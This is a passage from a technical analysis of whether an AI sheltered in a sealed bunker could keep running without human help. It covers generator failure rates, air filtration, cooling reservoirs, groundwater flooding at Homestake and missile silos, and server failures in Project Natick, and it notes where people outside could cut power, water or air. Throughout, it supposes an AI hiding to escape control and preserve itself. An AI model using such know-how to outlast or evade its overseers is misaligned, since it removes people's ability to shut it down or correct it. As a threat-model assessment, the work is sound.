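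Large gas engines run about twice as long between failures as diesels. For those above 800 kW, Marqusee and Stringer recommend a mean time to failure of 2,300 hours, which gives an 85 percent chance of lasting two weeks and a 38 percent chance of lasting 90 days. That figure is based on only 36 engine-years of records. Smaller gas engines do no better than diesels. Gas normally arrives by pipeline, so the site would need no fuel store, but someone outside could shut off the supply.

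Part of the large engines' advantage may come from being built for regular use instead of emergencies. Diesel versions of such "prime" generators exist, and a designer who expected months without grid power would probably choose them. Marqusee and Stringer give no figures for prime diesels. The 14 percent chance of a 90-day run applies to ordinary standby diesels, so a purpose-built site might do better.

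Solar power removes the need for fuel, and the panels almost never fail. The weak point is the inverter, which converts their direct current into the alternating current the site uses. A system with one central inverter has a mean time to failure of about 13,500 hours, which gives it a 73 percent chance of working through 180 days. Using several inverters makes a total loss much less likely, though each failure still reduces the output.

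If solar panels produced a fifth of their rated output on average, the reference site would need 6.5 MW of them, covering around ten hectares. They would also have to be in the open, where people could smash them or cut their cables without going near the bunker.

Batteries would have to power the site at night and during cloudy spells. The site uses 31 MWh a day, so a battery could plausibly cover a day or two, but replacing the six-month fuel store would take 5,600 MWh of battery capacity. As rough guidance, Marqusee and Stringer suggest a mean time to failure of more than 10,000 hours for large lithium-ion systems. The estimates they found ranged from 3,400 to 58,400 hours, and the highest came from a supplier.

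## Where do air, water and cooling come from once it is sealed?

A generator uses about 17 m³ of air for every litre of diesel it burns, and the fuel's energy ends up as about 10 kWh of heat. A crew also needs air, though much less. Once the facility is sealed, the air and the heat sink must already be inside.

### From the intake to the rooms

Outside air enters through a shaft and first passes through a blast valve. In the simplest kind, the pressure wave from an explosion pushes a plate shut, and a spring opens it again. Explosions also cause brief suction, so the valve has to withstand both pressure and suction. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2026), an international specification for shelter equipment, covers both.

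The air then passes through several filters. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Security Engineering* (2008), a manual on protecting buildings from airborne chemical, biological and radioactive material, gives the usual order. A coarse filter catches large dust and a finer "prefilter" catches much of the rest. A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter then stops at least 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometres across. Gases pass through all of these, so the next stage is activated carbon, which traps vapours on the enormous internal surface of its grains.

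Chlorine and some other gases don't stick to plain carbon, so manufacturers add metal compounds that react with them. But of 98 toxic industrial chemicals that a US Army laboratory evaluated, the treated carbon removes 34 effectively, 33 marginally and 31 poorly.

A fan drives the air through the filters and keeps the pressure indoors slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through cracks instead of in. Swiss shelters need a difference of at least 50 pascals, about the pressure under 5 mm of water. BABS's *Erläuterungen zu den Weisungen über die periodische Schutzbautenkontrolle (PSBK)* (2025), the Swiss civil protection office's notes for shelter inspectors, counts a shelter that cannot reach 50 pascals as out of service.

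The Corps prefers to keep the filters outside the protected rooms, since changing a dirty one could release whatever it has caught. The fan then goes before the filters, so the ducts after the filters are under pressure and any leak lets clean air out rather than dirty air in.

| Part | What goes wrong | Who deals with it | At a site without a crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast valve | Dirt, rust or paint stops it moving | Caretaker cleans it; specialist replaces it | Still needed |
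| Coarse filter and prefilter | Dust clogs them | Caretaker | Still needed |
| HEPA filter | Clogs in about 9 months alone, or 2 to 4 years behind a prefilter | Technician, followed by a leak test | Helpful for electronics |
| Activated carbon | Loses its reactive coating in 2 to 4 years | Technician, in protective clothing if it is contaminated | Largely unnecessary |
| Fan | Belts break and motors fail | Caretaker fits a belt; specialist repairs the motor | Still needed |
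| Door seals and flexible hoses | Rubber hardens and cracks | Caretaker or specialist | Less important |

The filter lifetimes are for continuous use in ordinary outdoor air. The Corps wrote its manual for terrorist attacks and industrial accidents, not for fully hardened sites, and WBDG, an online library of US building standards, has listed it as inactive since June 2025. Still, filters that last nine months or more are unlikely to force a site to stop operating in its first few months, unless smoke or dust from an attack clogs them.

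An AI could tell that a HEPA filter was clogging from the pressure needed to push air through it. A clean filter needs 245 to 380 pascals, and owners usually replace it once dust has raised that to between 750 and 1,000. But a person or a capable robot would have to remove the old filter, fit the new one and check that no air was leaking around its edges. In 2005, a professional leak test cost about $15,000 for a single system.

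Much of the routine work in Swiss shelters is simple. BABS tells caretakers to beat or vacuum the dust out of prefilter mats and to treat rubber hoses with silicone or tallow. Every belt-driven fan needs a labelled spare belt. Protection civile Vaud's *Aide memoire entretien abris*, a checklist from one Swiss canton, tells owners to clean the air intake every year and check that the blast valve's cover still moves.

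Swiss shelters use muscle power as a backup when the electricity fails. OFPP's *Recueil des exigences techniques RET-11* (2026), the same civil protection office's rules for small shelter fans, requires a hand crank on each fan. Turning the crank may take no more than 135 watts, roughly the effort of steady cycling, and the gears must last at least 700 hours. Older hospital and nursing-home shelters also have hand pumps for water and sewage. A sheltered AI without a crew would need a second motor in place of each crank.

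### How long a crew can breathe with the intakes shut

In a sealed room, the carbon dioxide that people breathe out becomes a problem before they run short of oxygen. The time they have is

t = V × Δf / (n × p)

where V is the volume of air in the room, Δf is the permitted rise in the fraction of carbon dioxide, n is the number of people, and p is the carbon dioxide that each of them produces. Someone doing desk work produces about 0.02 m³ an hour.

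Suppose 20 people share 2,000 m³ of air and will accept a rise of one percentage point, which is about twice the usual limit for a working day. They have

2,000 × 0.01 / (20 × 0.02) = 50 hours

Over those 50 hours, oxygen would fall only from 20.9 to about 19.7 percent, which is harmless. If the crew accepted a rise of three percentage points in carbon dioxide, they could stay sealed in for six days, but by the end many would have headaches and be breathing hard.

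A small supply of filtered air is enough to limit carbon dioxide buildup. OFPP allows 3 m³ per person per hour in the emergency mode of the largest of its small fans, which would hold carbon dioxide at about 0.7 percentage points above the outdoor level. Twenty people would need 60 m³ an hour.

If the air outside is unusable, the crew needs stored oxygen and scrubbers to remove carbon dioxide. A simple scrubber blows air through a canister of an alkaline chemical such as lithium hydroxide, which reacts with the carbon dioxide to form a solid carbonate. Each person uses at least 1 kg of lithium hydroxide a day, and someone has to change the canisters. According to the Department of the Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects, Facility Support Systems* (1983), the reaction typically releases 1,000 to 1,100 Btu per pound of carbon dioxide. This adds about 25 watts of heat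 per person.

Oxygen can come from pressurized cylinders, liquid oxygen tanks or "candles" of sodium chlorate, which give off oxygen as they burn. Nuclear submarines make theirs by splitting water. The Army allows 1.4 kg of oxygen per person per day, nearly twice what a desk worker uses. At that rate, 20 people would need about 0.8 tonnes for a month, or around 60 large cylinders. The oxygen and at least 0.6 tonnes of lithium hydroxide to absorb carbon dioxide would fit in one small room. Heat would become a problem at a site full of computers well before the month was over.

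### Storing heat in a reservoir

Cheyenne Mountain has an underground reservoir of 4.5 million gallons (17,000 m³) that serves as a heat sink, according to Military Wiki's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex*, a volunteer-edited page. If the water warmed by 20 °C, it would absorb

17,000,000 kg × 4,190 J/kg·°C × 20 °C ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² J

or about 395 MWh. The reference site, at 1.3 MW, would take 13 days to produce that much heat.

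Cheyenne Mountain could produce heat much faster. If its six generators ran at their full combined output of 10.5 MW, the electricity alone would produce enough heat to warm the reservoir by 20 °C in about a day and a half.

The 13-day figure also depends on the electricity arriving by cable or coming from batteries. If a diesel engine inside the bunker generates it, the reservoir must also absorb heat from the engine. At 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, the reference site's engine burns 351 litres an hour and releases about 3.5 MW of heat, including 1.3 MW that first passes through the computers and other equipment as electricity. The Department of the Army estimates that engine exhaust can carry away about 20 percent of a site's waste heat. The remaining 2.8 MW would warm the reservoir by 20 °C in six days.

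A larger reservoir would quickly become impractical, because each litre of diesel would need about 340 litres of water to absorb its heat. The six-month fuel store fits in a cube 11.5 m on each side, but the cooling water would fill a cube 80 m on each side.

At half load, the 13 days would become 26. A site can also cool its reservoir again once it has access to outside air. For moderately hardened sites, the Army's design uses an ordinary cooling tower on the surface to keep the reservoir cold until an attack. People outside could disable that tower without entering the bunker.

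The Army also describes letting the engines' coolant boil and venting the steam, which cuts the water storage needed for the heat the coolant carries by a factor of 10 to 25. The site then loses that water and needs an opening for the steam.

Civil defence shelters are a poor guide to cooling computers because they mainly house people. BABS tells owners to remove refrigeration machinery unless the emergency generator needs it.

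### Evaporation and the water supply

Evaporating water absorbs far more heat than warming it. At normal cooling-tower temperatures, each kilogram that evaporates takes away about 2.4 million joules, 29 times as much as it would absorb by warming 20 °C. A megawatt of heat, running all day, therefore evaporates

86,400 MJ / 2.43 MJ per kg ≈ 35,500 kg

or about 35 m³ of water. The Department of the Army uses a planning figure of 55 cubic feet per megawatt-hour, which comes to 37 m³ a day. Real towers can use a quarter more, because minerals build up in the remaining water and operators have to drain some of it off.

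The reference site would evaporate about 46 m³ of water a day if its electricity came from outside, or 100 m³ if it also had to cool its diesel generators. Twenty people using 50 litres each for drinking and washing would need only 1 m³ a day.

Swiss shelters store water in tanks with a gauge marked off in 14 days of supply. The outlet sits 15 cm above the floor to leave sediment behind, and a hose coupling lets people refill the tank in an emergency. BABS wants the emergency pipes empty and dry between uses, because standing water breeds bacteria and corrodes metal. Someone has to empty a tank to inspect it properly.

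Cheyenne Mountain has a second reservoir of 1.5 million gallons (5,700 m³) for general use and firefighting. That much water could run the reference site's cooling tower for about four months on outside electricity, or eight weeks on diesel. Springs might make the stored water unnecessary. Military Wiki reports that those inside Cheyenne Mountain produce more water than the base uses. A flow of 1.2 litres per second, about that of five or six kitchen taps, would replace the 100 m³ a day that the tower would use on diesel.

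A site could avoid evaporation by running cold water past its equipment and letting it flow away warm, as sealed computing capsules do with seawater. This uses much more water than evaporative cooling. Removing 1.3 MW of heat takes 31 litres per second if the water warms by 10 °C. An underground lake or a river could supply that, but a small spring could not.

If a sheltered AI gets its water from a town main, people outside can cut off the supply by closing a valve. A spring inside the mountain would be much harder to cut off, but the AI would still depend on pumps and cooling-tower fans. Cooling towers also need regular cleaning to remove scale and algae, and the Army describes evaporative condensers, a closely related design, as undesirable from a maintenance standpoint.

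### Letting the rock absorb it

Some of the heat soaks into the surrounding rock. The flow is strong at first, but it weakens as the rock nearest the wall warms up. For a large flat wall that stays ΔT warmer than the rock was at the start, the heat flow per square metre after time t is

q = k × ΔT / √(π × α × t)

where k is the rock's thermal conductivity and α is its thermal diffusivity, which measures how fast a change in temperature spreads through it. Typical values for granite are 3 W/m·°C and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s. With a difference of 20 °C, each square metre absorbs about 97 watts after one day, 18 watts after 30 days and 7 watts after 180 days.

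These small flows add up in Cheyenne Mountain's main tunnels, where the dimensions on Military Wiki imply a little over 40,000 m² of bare rock, including floors and ceilings. This rock would absorb nearly 0.8 MW of heat after a month and about 0.3 MW after six months. A smaller bunker with 4,000 m² of rock surface would lose only about 30 kW to the rock after six months, or 2 percent of the reference site's load. Rock alone could therefore cool an AI that had switched off almost all its computers, but not one working at full capacity.

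| Where the reference site's heat goes | With electricity from outside | With diesels inside | Needs outside air for cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 m³ of water, warmed by 20 °C | 13 days | 6 days | No |
| The same water, evaporated | About 12 months | About 5½ months | Yes |
| 4,000 m² of rock, warmed by 20 °C | Absorbs about 2% of the heat after six months | Absorbs about 1% | No |
| Outside air, through radiators | No limit from water | No limit from water | Yes, the most |

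These figures leave out breakdowns. They also slightly overstate how much cooling the reservoir can provide, because refrigeration machines use more power, and so produce more heat, as the water warms.

### Why diesels and sealed doors don't go together

A diesel engine typically takes in about 25 kg of air for each kilogram of fuel. The reference site burns 295 kg of fuel an hour, so its engine needs roughly 6,000 m³ of air an hour. That is 100 times what 20 people need in emergency mode. If the engine drew on the crew's air, it would take in all 2,000 m³ in 20 minutes.

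Filtering the engine's air to the standard people need would take 20 of the largest fans in OFPP's rules, which each deliver 300 m³ an hour through a gas filter. Engines can run on air that would poison a crew, as long as most of the dust is gone. Designers can therefore give them their own coarse filters and keep the engine room apart from the living area. BABS's inspectors check for a separate airlock between the two.

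The engine's intake and exhaust both need protection from blast. ISO treats exhaust valves separately because they have to withstand heat without restricting the exhaust too much. The Department of the Army describes experiments in which pressure pulses of several hundred pounds per square inch had relatively little effect on the diesel engines themselves when the pulses reached the intake and exhaust at the same moment.

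By the Army's ratios, the reference site would need openings for about 600,000 m³ of outside air an hour if it were cooled with radiators, or half that with cooling towers. A site can avoid these openings for a few days by using a reservoir, but it still needs air for combustion.

Engineers have tried to run diesels without outside air. The engine reuses its exhaust after one machine cools the gas and another removes the carbon dioxide, and stored oxygen replaces what the fuel has burned. The Army estimated from an experimental system that this would take about 3,200 lb (1,450 kg) of oxygen per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the reference site would use 45 tonnes of oxygen a day to run its engines, while its 20 people would need 27 kg.

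In 1983 the Army considered batteries the only practical power source for a fully sealed site, because fuel cells, small reactors and closed-cycle engines all needed more development. Some submarines have since run engines on stored oxygen, but at much lower power than the reference site needs. A reactor would not need air to run, but the site would still need a way to get rid of its heat.

A sheltered AI that kept its doors and intakes shut would therefore have to run on batteries, which could plausibly last a day or two, or on electricity from a cable that people outside could cut. Diesel generators would need an open intake. Several generators may share one intake, in which case blocking it would stop them all. BABS has inspectors check the intake shafts for obstructions, including plants growing over the shafts, and someone has to go outside to clear them.

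## What happens underground when the pumps stop?

A bunker that stores water for cooling may also have to pump groundwater out. Below a depth called the water table, groundwater fills every crack and pore in the ground. The air in a chamber dug below that depth is at ordinary pressure, but the water in the surrounding rock is under about one extra atmosphere of pressure for every 10 m of water above it. This difference pushes water into the chamber.

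In hard rock, nearly all of this water arrives through fractures and joints. The flow through a crack rises with the cube of its width, so a crack twice as wide lets in eight times as much. In *Hydrogeology of the vicinity of Homestake mine, South Dakota, USA*, Murdoch, Germanovich and colleagues modelled the groundwater around a deep gold mine and found that the top 100 m or so of rock is several orders of magnitude more permeable than the rock below, because the weight of the ground squeezes deeper cracks almost shut. A shallow bunker can therefore leak more than a deep one, even though the water pressure around it is lower.

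Drains carry the water to sumps, which are pits at the lowest points of the site. When a sump fills to a set level, a float switch starts a pump, which pushes the water up a pipe to the surface. The power it needs is

P = ρ × g × Q × h / η

where ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, Q is the flow, h is the height of the lift and η is the pump's efficiency. Lifting one litre per second through 100 m at 60 percent efficiency takes 1.6 kW. A diesel generator would burn about 11 litres a day to supply that, compared with the 8,400 litres that the reference site uses for everything.

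Pumps are harder to maintain than to power. Silt fills sumps and wears away the spinning parts of pumps, float switches stick, and seals leak. A second pump helps if the first breaks down, but silt can clog both if they stand in the same sump. They may also share a discharge pipe, which people outside could block where it reaches the surface.

### Estimating the time to flood

If the pumps stop, the time until water reaches the equipment is roughly

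t = V / Q

where V is the open volume below the equipment and Q is the rate of inflow. Suppose a small bunker has a floor of 1,000 m², a 50 m³ sump, and switchgear and pump motors standing 30 cm above the floor. The open volume is then 350 m³. An inflow of one litre per second is 86 m³ a day, so the water would reach the equipment in about four days.

| Inflow | Time until water reaches the equipment | Time if there is also an empty floor below, 3 m high |
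|---|---|---|
| 0.1 litres per second | 40 days | 13 months |
| 1 litre per second | 4 days | 39 days |
| 10 litres per second | 10 hours | 4 days |

The empty floor in the last column serves the same purpose as the drainage reservoir in the Army's 1983 plan. A reservoir would need to hold about 15,600 m³ to store six months of inflow at one litre per second, which is nearly the volume of Cheyenne Mountain's heat sink. A site could use some of the water instead of storing it. The reference site's cooling tower would evaporate at least half of that inflow, but the site would still need a working pump to lift the water to the tower.

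Inflow slows as the water rises, because the water inside pushes back. If the floor is H metres below the water table and the water is h metres deep, the inflow through the floor falls to roughly

Q = Q₀ × (1 − h/H)

where Q₀ is the inflow when the chamber is empty. In a bunker 50 m below the water table, 30 cm of water reduces the inflow by only 0.6 percent, so the slowdown comes far too late to save the machines. It matters much more in a mine or a tall silo. Groundwater Project's *Underground Mines*, a textbook chapter, describes mines as refilling fastest at first and then more and more slowly, and mines in dry climates as generally taking longer.

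### Homestake fills with water

The Homestake gold mine in Lead, South Dakota, has the best records of what happens after the pumps stop. Its miners dug about 600 km of tunnels and shafts, reaching more than 2,450 m below the surface (Heise, 2026, *Construction and Science of SURF*). Mining ended in December 2001, but the owners kept the pumps running for another 18 months while physicists and the state tried to turn the mine into a laboratory. On 30 May 2003 a National Science Foundation committee chose Homestake as the best site for the laboratory. But the project still had no approved plan or funding, and the owners switched the pumps off on 10 June, according to the South Dakota Department of Agriculture and Natural Resources.

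The water rose for more than five years, climbing about 1,100 m at an average of 18 m a month. It peaked in August 2008 at 1,381 m below the surface. Murdoch and colleagues report that observers tracked its rise by noting when the electrical circuits on each level shorted out.

These records provide a test of the flooding formula. Before the flood, an engineer had estimated the open volume between depths of 1,400 and 2,400 m at 5 million m³. Natural inflow in the early 1990s was between 42 and 48 litres per second. Dividing the volume by the middle of that range gives three and a half years, about a third less than the flooding actually took.

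Most of the error probably came from the volume. Murdoch and colleagues calculated that 6.5 million m³ of water had entered by 2008, and using that figure raises the estimate to 4.6 years. Slowing inflow can account for the rest, since the average over the whole period was only about 40 litres per second. An engineer who knew the mine well could therefore have predicted the flooding time to within a couple of years. For a small bunker, the inflow is likely to be more uncertain than the volume, because a single wide fracture could multiply it.

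### Getting the mine back

The South Dakota Science and Technology Authority, the state body that took over the mine, began sustained pumping on 5 June 2008. *Hydrologic evaluation of post-closure flooding and dewatering of the Homestake Mine* (Zhan, 2010) reports an initial rate of 41 litres per second, below the mine's average inflow of 46, which helps explain why the water kept rising for another two months. By March 2009 the rate had reached 81 litres per second.

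The average over those months was 60 litres per second, so roughly three-quarters of the pumping only offset new inflow. The water dropped below the planned laboratory, 4,850 feet (1,478 m) down, in May 2009. Heise estimates that the laboratory level had been under water for 16 months.

Lesko, Acheson and colleagues (2011) report in *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* that the rising water had covered switchgear, motors and cables, and that most of the mine's electrical equipment was unusable. Crews salvaged one pair of heavy cables and used it to restart pumps at three stations in the Ross Shaft, one of the two main routes down. The authority had to buy new switchgear and motor starters for the pumps.

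Inspectors judged that up to half of the steel framework in the Ross Shaft would need replacing. The shaft is about 5,000 feet deep, and the water had covered less than a tenth of it, so most of the damaged steel had never been under water. It had been wearing and rusting in damp air since the 1930s. Miners had maintained it until 2003, and repairs resumed only in 2006.

Storms caused faster flooding. In 2008, heavy rain released sand onto one level, and some of the sand went down the Ross Shaft. On another level, ponded water had broken through a pile of rock and carried debris 800 feet (240 m), damaging ventilation fans. Workers built more than 60 walls to divert such surges. Much of the stormwater enters through an open pit above the old workings, and a purpose-built bunker would not have such a pit.

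During a later storm, 8.75 inches (22 cm) of rain fell in five days, and the Sanford Underground Research Facility sent its researchers to the surface. The deep pool was then about 5,900 feet down. The laboratory estimated in *Sanford Lab takes precautions after 8.75 inches of rain in five days* that the pool would take about a year to reach the experiments, even with the deep pumps off.

### The work of staying dry

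About 4,000 m³ of water still flows into Homestake each day. Operators have kept the water level around 6,000 feet (1,830 m) below the surface since April 2012, and *The Sanford Underground Research Facility at Homestake* (2014) gives cost and safety as the reasons for not pumping it lower. Lifting the average inflow to the surface from that depth takes about 1 MW at the old pumps' 81 percent efficiency, as much power as the reference site's computers use.

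One July, the pump in the deep pool at Sanford Underground Research Facility failed. The water rose 105 feet (32 m) over the next 80 days, until a contractor lowered a smaller pump into place. The facility's *Deep-water pumping resumes* credits a large team from the laboratory, including engineers, a rope technician and an electrical safety specialist. The team had not yet found out why the original pump failed. There was time for a repair lasting weeks because the water still had hundreds of feet to rise before it reached the laboratory.

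More recently, the laboratory replaced a worn-out pump 3,650 feet down. The new pump and motor weighed 15,600 lb (7.1 tonnes), the transformer 12,000 lb, and the pipe more than 40,000 lb. Crews had to take all of it down in the shaft's lift. Sanford Underground Research Facility's *SURF Completes 3650 Level pump room overhaul in first phase of dewatering* reports that the laboratory's workshop altered some ready-made pipe supports that did not fit. A bunker's pumps would usually be much smaller, perhaps light enough for two people to carry, but someone would still have to disconnect the old pump, lift it out and seal the new joints.

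The large volume below the laboratory also reduces the pumps' need for backup power. Lesko and colleagues planned no emergency generators for the main pumping stations. Such a site can wait months for the grid to come back, but a bunker that would flood in four days needs backup power for its pumps.

### Missile silos under water

Homestake is far larger than any bunker, and most of its tunnels are bare rock. Abandoned missile silos are closer in size to a bunker and have thick concrete walls, but they also flood.

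From 1961 to 1965, the US Air Force operated a Titan I missile complex near Bennett, Colorado, with three missile silos, a control center and its own diesel power plant, all underground. While the site was in service, groundwater and surface water collected in its sumps, and pumps lifted it to the surface. In 1990 inspectors climbed in and found 81 feet (25 m) of water in one silo, 67.5 feet in another and 36 feet in the third, according to the U.S. Army Environmental Center's *Site Inspection Sampling and Analysis Plan* (1995). Water also filled the lowest rooms of two of the three buildings that had held the launch equipment.

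Water collected in the silos even though the area is dry, with only about 15 inches (38 cm) of rain a year. The inspectors did not establish where the water came from, and some of it may have been rain. The three silos were identical and equally old, yet one held more than twice as much water as another, which suggests that leaks are hard to predict from a building's plans.

The deepest water amounts to about 2,900 m³. That averages just over 300 litres a day over 25 years, though the silo may have filled faster early on and then stopped. At that rate, water would take about three years to reach the equipment in the worked example's small bunker. In the Titan power plant, the water was still below the metal floor after 25 years.

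Other silos have flooded in wetter places. Hamar's *Titan 1 Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Complex 4C* shows natural groundwater partly covering a junction box in a silo near Chico, California. One silo in Texas holds so much water that people dive in it. Groundwater seeps through the concrete walls and keeps the water fresh, according to *Texas Highways*.

The Air Force still has to keep water out of the silos it uses. Its Minuteman missiles stand in silos with no crew inside, and maintainers drive out to them. Around F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, engineers have been reshaping the ground at launch sites and designing a system to pump water away from the blast doors, according to Macilvaine (2021), in *ICBM Missile Engineering Office Supports Maintenance of Facilities in the Missile Field*. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that the Air Force may need to operate these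 missiles for another 25 years, so this work may have to continue too.

After a winter of record snowfall at Minot in North Dakota, meltwater got past an earthen bank and into a launch tube. The sump pump worked as intended and removed the water, but the Air Force still had to send the missile to a depot in Utah. The U.S. Air Force's *Melting snow causes flooding at Minot launch facility* also reports that crews had been watching 150 sites and protecting some with extra pumps, banks and sandbags. An automatic pump can therefore protect an unstaffed site from a moderate leak, but at Minot people had also worked to limit how much water reached it.

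### Sites that stay dry without pumps

A chamber above the water table has no steady inflow, although rain can still seep down through cracks. The water table can be very deep. National Academies Press describes a 1980 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory design for burying missiles in ground where it was 2,000 feet (610 m) down. A bunker 300 m deep in such ground would be well above the water table.

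Sites inside mountains can also stay dry below the water table if the tunnel slopes gently down to an entrance on the hillside, so that water runs out by itself. Many old mines drain this way, and the Groundwater Project notes that their owners may have to treat the outflow for many decades after closure. Such a drain needs no power and has no moving parts, but mineral deposits or fallen rock can block it, and so could people outside if they found the outlet.

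### Where flooding would stop a sheltered AI

Flooding is most dangerous to a small bunker that lies below the water table, has no natural outlet and keeps its electrical equipment on the lowest floor. If the surrounding rock is wet and badly fractured, the bunker could lose power within hours or days of its last pump failing. With less permeable rock or a good concrete lining, losing power would take weeks to years. A site with a large empty space below its machinery has more time, and one that drains through a hillside may never flood.

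A sheltered AI could monitor the water level, switch to a spare pump and shut down the lowest-lying computers before the water reached them. Once the last pump failed, it would need a person or a capable robot to install another. If water covered the switchgear before the new pump was running, the site would also need new electrical equipment, and someone would have to pump the site dry before installing it.

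## How long do computers run when nobody touches them?

Most parts of a computer don't move, and software can shift work from a failed machine to the others. A room of servers can keep running for years as individual machines fail, so long as its power, cooling and network keep working. The best-documented test is Project Natick, in which Microsoft left a sealed capsule of servers on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, for just over two years.

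### Six failures in 25 months

The capsule was about the size of a shipping container. According to Microsoft, it held 12 racks with 864 of the company's standard servers and used 240 kW. Engineers filled it with dry nitrogen at atmospheric pressure, bolted it shut and lowered it 117 feet (36 m) to the seabed on 1 June 2018. They brought it up on 9 July 2020. For comparison, Microsoft ran a smaller group of servers in an ordinary data center on land.

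Press accounts differ on how many servers failed in the capsule. BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* gives eight out of 855. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives six out of 855, and eight out of 135 on land. DCD's count is almost certainly right, because it fits Microsoft's statement that the capsule had one-eighth of the land group's failure rate. By that count, 0.7 percent of the servers in the capsule failed and 5.9 percent of those on land, a ratio of 8.4. Eight failures in the capsule would make the ratio only 6.3. The BBC may have used the land group's number by mistake. The ratio barely changes if the capsule held 864 servers instead of 855.

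At the land group's rate, about 51 of the capsule's servers would have failed instead of six. That gap is too wide to be luck, but the ratio between the two rates is uncertain because so few servers failed in either group. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 24.

The 855 servers in the capsule ran for a combined 1,800 years and failed at a rate of 0.33 percent a year, compared with 2.8 percent on land. Each used less than 300 watts, and the reference site could power about 3,600 of them. The site would lose about 12 servers a year at the capsule's rate and about 100 at the land rate.

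Microsoft designed the capsule to run for up to five years without maintenance. It planned to leave failed servers switched off and replace the whole set about every five years. Nobody has tested how the servers would perform after five years. Disks, fans and power supplies wear out, so the failure rate would probably rise eventually.

### Why so few failed

Microsoft has offered several explanations: nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, the sea kept the temperature steady, and nobody was inside to knock a cable or jostle a component. In 2020, it hypothesized that the nitrogen and the absence of people were likely the main causes, and engineers sent a handful of failed servers to its headquarters for analysis.

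The trial could not separate these causes because the capsule differed from the land racks in all of these ways at once, and its air was also drier. To separate them, Microsoft would have needed more groups, such as servers on land in a nitrogen-filled room that technicians regularly entered, and others in an ordinary room that nobody entered.

If handling caused most of the failures on land, a bunker's servers would start failing less often as soon as the technicians left. If oxygen and moisture caused them, servers in an ordinary room would keep failing at the land rate, or faster if the air underground became damp. A builder could fill the room with nitrogen in advance, which would also prevent most fires. But people can't breathe nitrogen, so technicians would have to air the room out or carry their own air supply each time they went in.

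Even at the land rate of 2.8 percent a year, a site would still have about three-quarters of its servers working after ten years, if the rate stayed constant.

Software can reduce the loss further. Microsoft's *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* introduces Hyrax, a system that switches off a server's faulty parts and keeps the rest in use. Switching off a memory module can slow the whole server, because a server normally spreads its data across all its modules so that it can read from several at once. The software that assigns work also has to account for the reduced capacity of these servers. None of this requires anyone to touch the hardware, so a sheltered AI that controlled the servers' management software could do it too.

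### What Natick left on shore

Natick is much weaker evidence about a whole bunker, because most of the equipment that would need maintainers was outside the capsule. A cable from the Orkney grid supplied electricity and carried data, and a shore station took over control once the capsule was on the seabed. Microsoft says the cooling system, adapted from submarines, piped seawater through radiators on the back of each rack and returned it to the sea. The capsule needed no fuel store, diesel engine or cooling tower.

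It also needed little power for cooling. In the project's first trial, a 105-day test off California in 2015, everything other than the servers added 7 percent to the servers' electricity use, compared with 30 percent for cooling and other equipment at the reference site.

People on land also had to keep the data link working. The capsule's connection to the corporate network was due to shut down at the end of May 2020, several weeks before the recovery. New equipment would have taken two to three months to arrive, so network engineers built a replacement link in software, running from a company site in London to the Orkney shore (Microsoft, 2020). An AI might manage that kind of repair without help, but the new link ran over a line the company leased, and the line's owner could have cut it off.

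Microsoft has not built another capsule. Noelle Walsh, who heads its cloud operations, told DCD that the project "worked" but that she was not building undersea data centers anywhere. Asked about data centers without people, she said the company was looking at robots mainly to move heavy servers and still needed its staff.

### Commercial capsules in China

Chinese companies have gone further with the Hainan site, in the sea off southern China, which began operating in December 2022. *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers*, from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes cabins 35 m down, each with 24 racks and room for up to 500 servers. Repairs may require lifting an entire module to the surface.

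The operator's general manager, Su Yang, said in June 2025 that Hainan had had no server failures and needed no on-site maintenance since it opened, according to Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025). That would be better than Natick's record. If one full cabin of 500 servers had run for the whole two and a half years, about four would have failed at Natick's undersea rate, and the chance of none failing would have been under 2 percent.

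The claim could still be true. The cabins may have been partly empty at first, and a photograph published by MERICS shows the operator lowering a computing cluster into the water as late as February 2025. The operator might also not count a server as failed if software moved its work elsewhere. But the claim comes from a company that wants to sell more capsules, and it adds little to Natick's figures without the number of servers and a definition of failure.

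A larger project off Shanghai, Lingang, began operating in May 2026. China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) puts its planned capacity at 24 MW, a hundred times Natick's power use. The developer had earlier described a first phase of 2.3 MW, with the rest to follow. Undersea cables bring electricity directly from offshore wind farms, bypassing the public grid.

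Lingang has not been open long enough to provide a useful failure record. The developer expected to get a little over 90 percent of the full site's power from offshore wind, so some would have to come from elsewhere. Wind turbines need no fuel deliveries, but they do need technicians and are as exposed as solar panels.

### When one failure stops the whole job

Natick's servers were not much like the computers that run large AI models, which use graphics processing units (GPUs). A server with eight GPUs can draw around 10 kW, about as much as 36 of the servers in the capsule. GPUs also run hot, and they often work together on a single job.

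Training a large model is the extreme case. Thousands of GPUs each do part of every calculation and then exchange results, so if one stops, the others have to wait. If a job needs N machines and each has the same mean time to failure, the average time between stops is

T = MTTF / N

Meta reported in 2024 that a job training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The company attributed around 78 percent of the stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The reference site could power about 800 GPUs of that generation. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job that used all of them would stop every two or three days.

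Meta reported that automation handled all but three of those stops without significant intervention by its staff. But restarting a job is easier than repairing a broken server, and Meta had technicians for the repairs.

Permanent hardware failures would cause fewer stops. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) sets out a maintenance plan for a 1 MW data center in orbit. Its processors sit in 200 removable cartridges of 5 kW each, and Turyshev assumes that each cartridge has a 12 percent chance of failing permanently in a year. At that rate, 24 cartridges would fail each year, and a job that needed all 200 would stop about every 15 days.

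To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the job's current state from which it can restart. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Turyshev gives the usual approximation for the best interval:

τ = √(2 × s / R)

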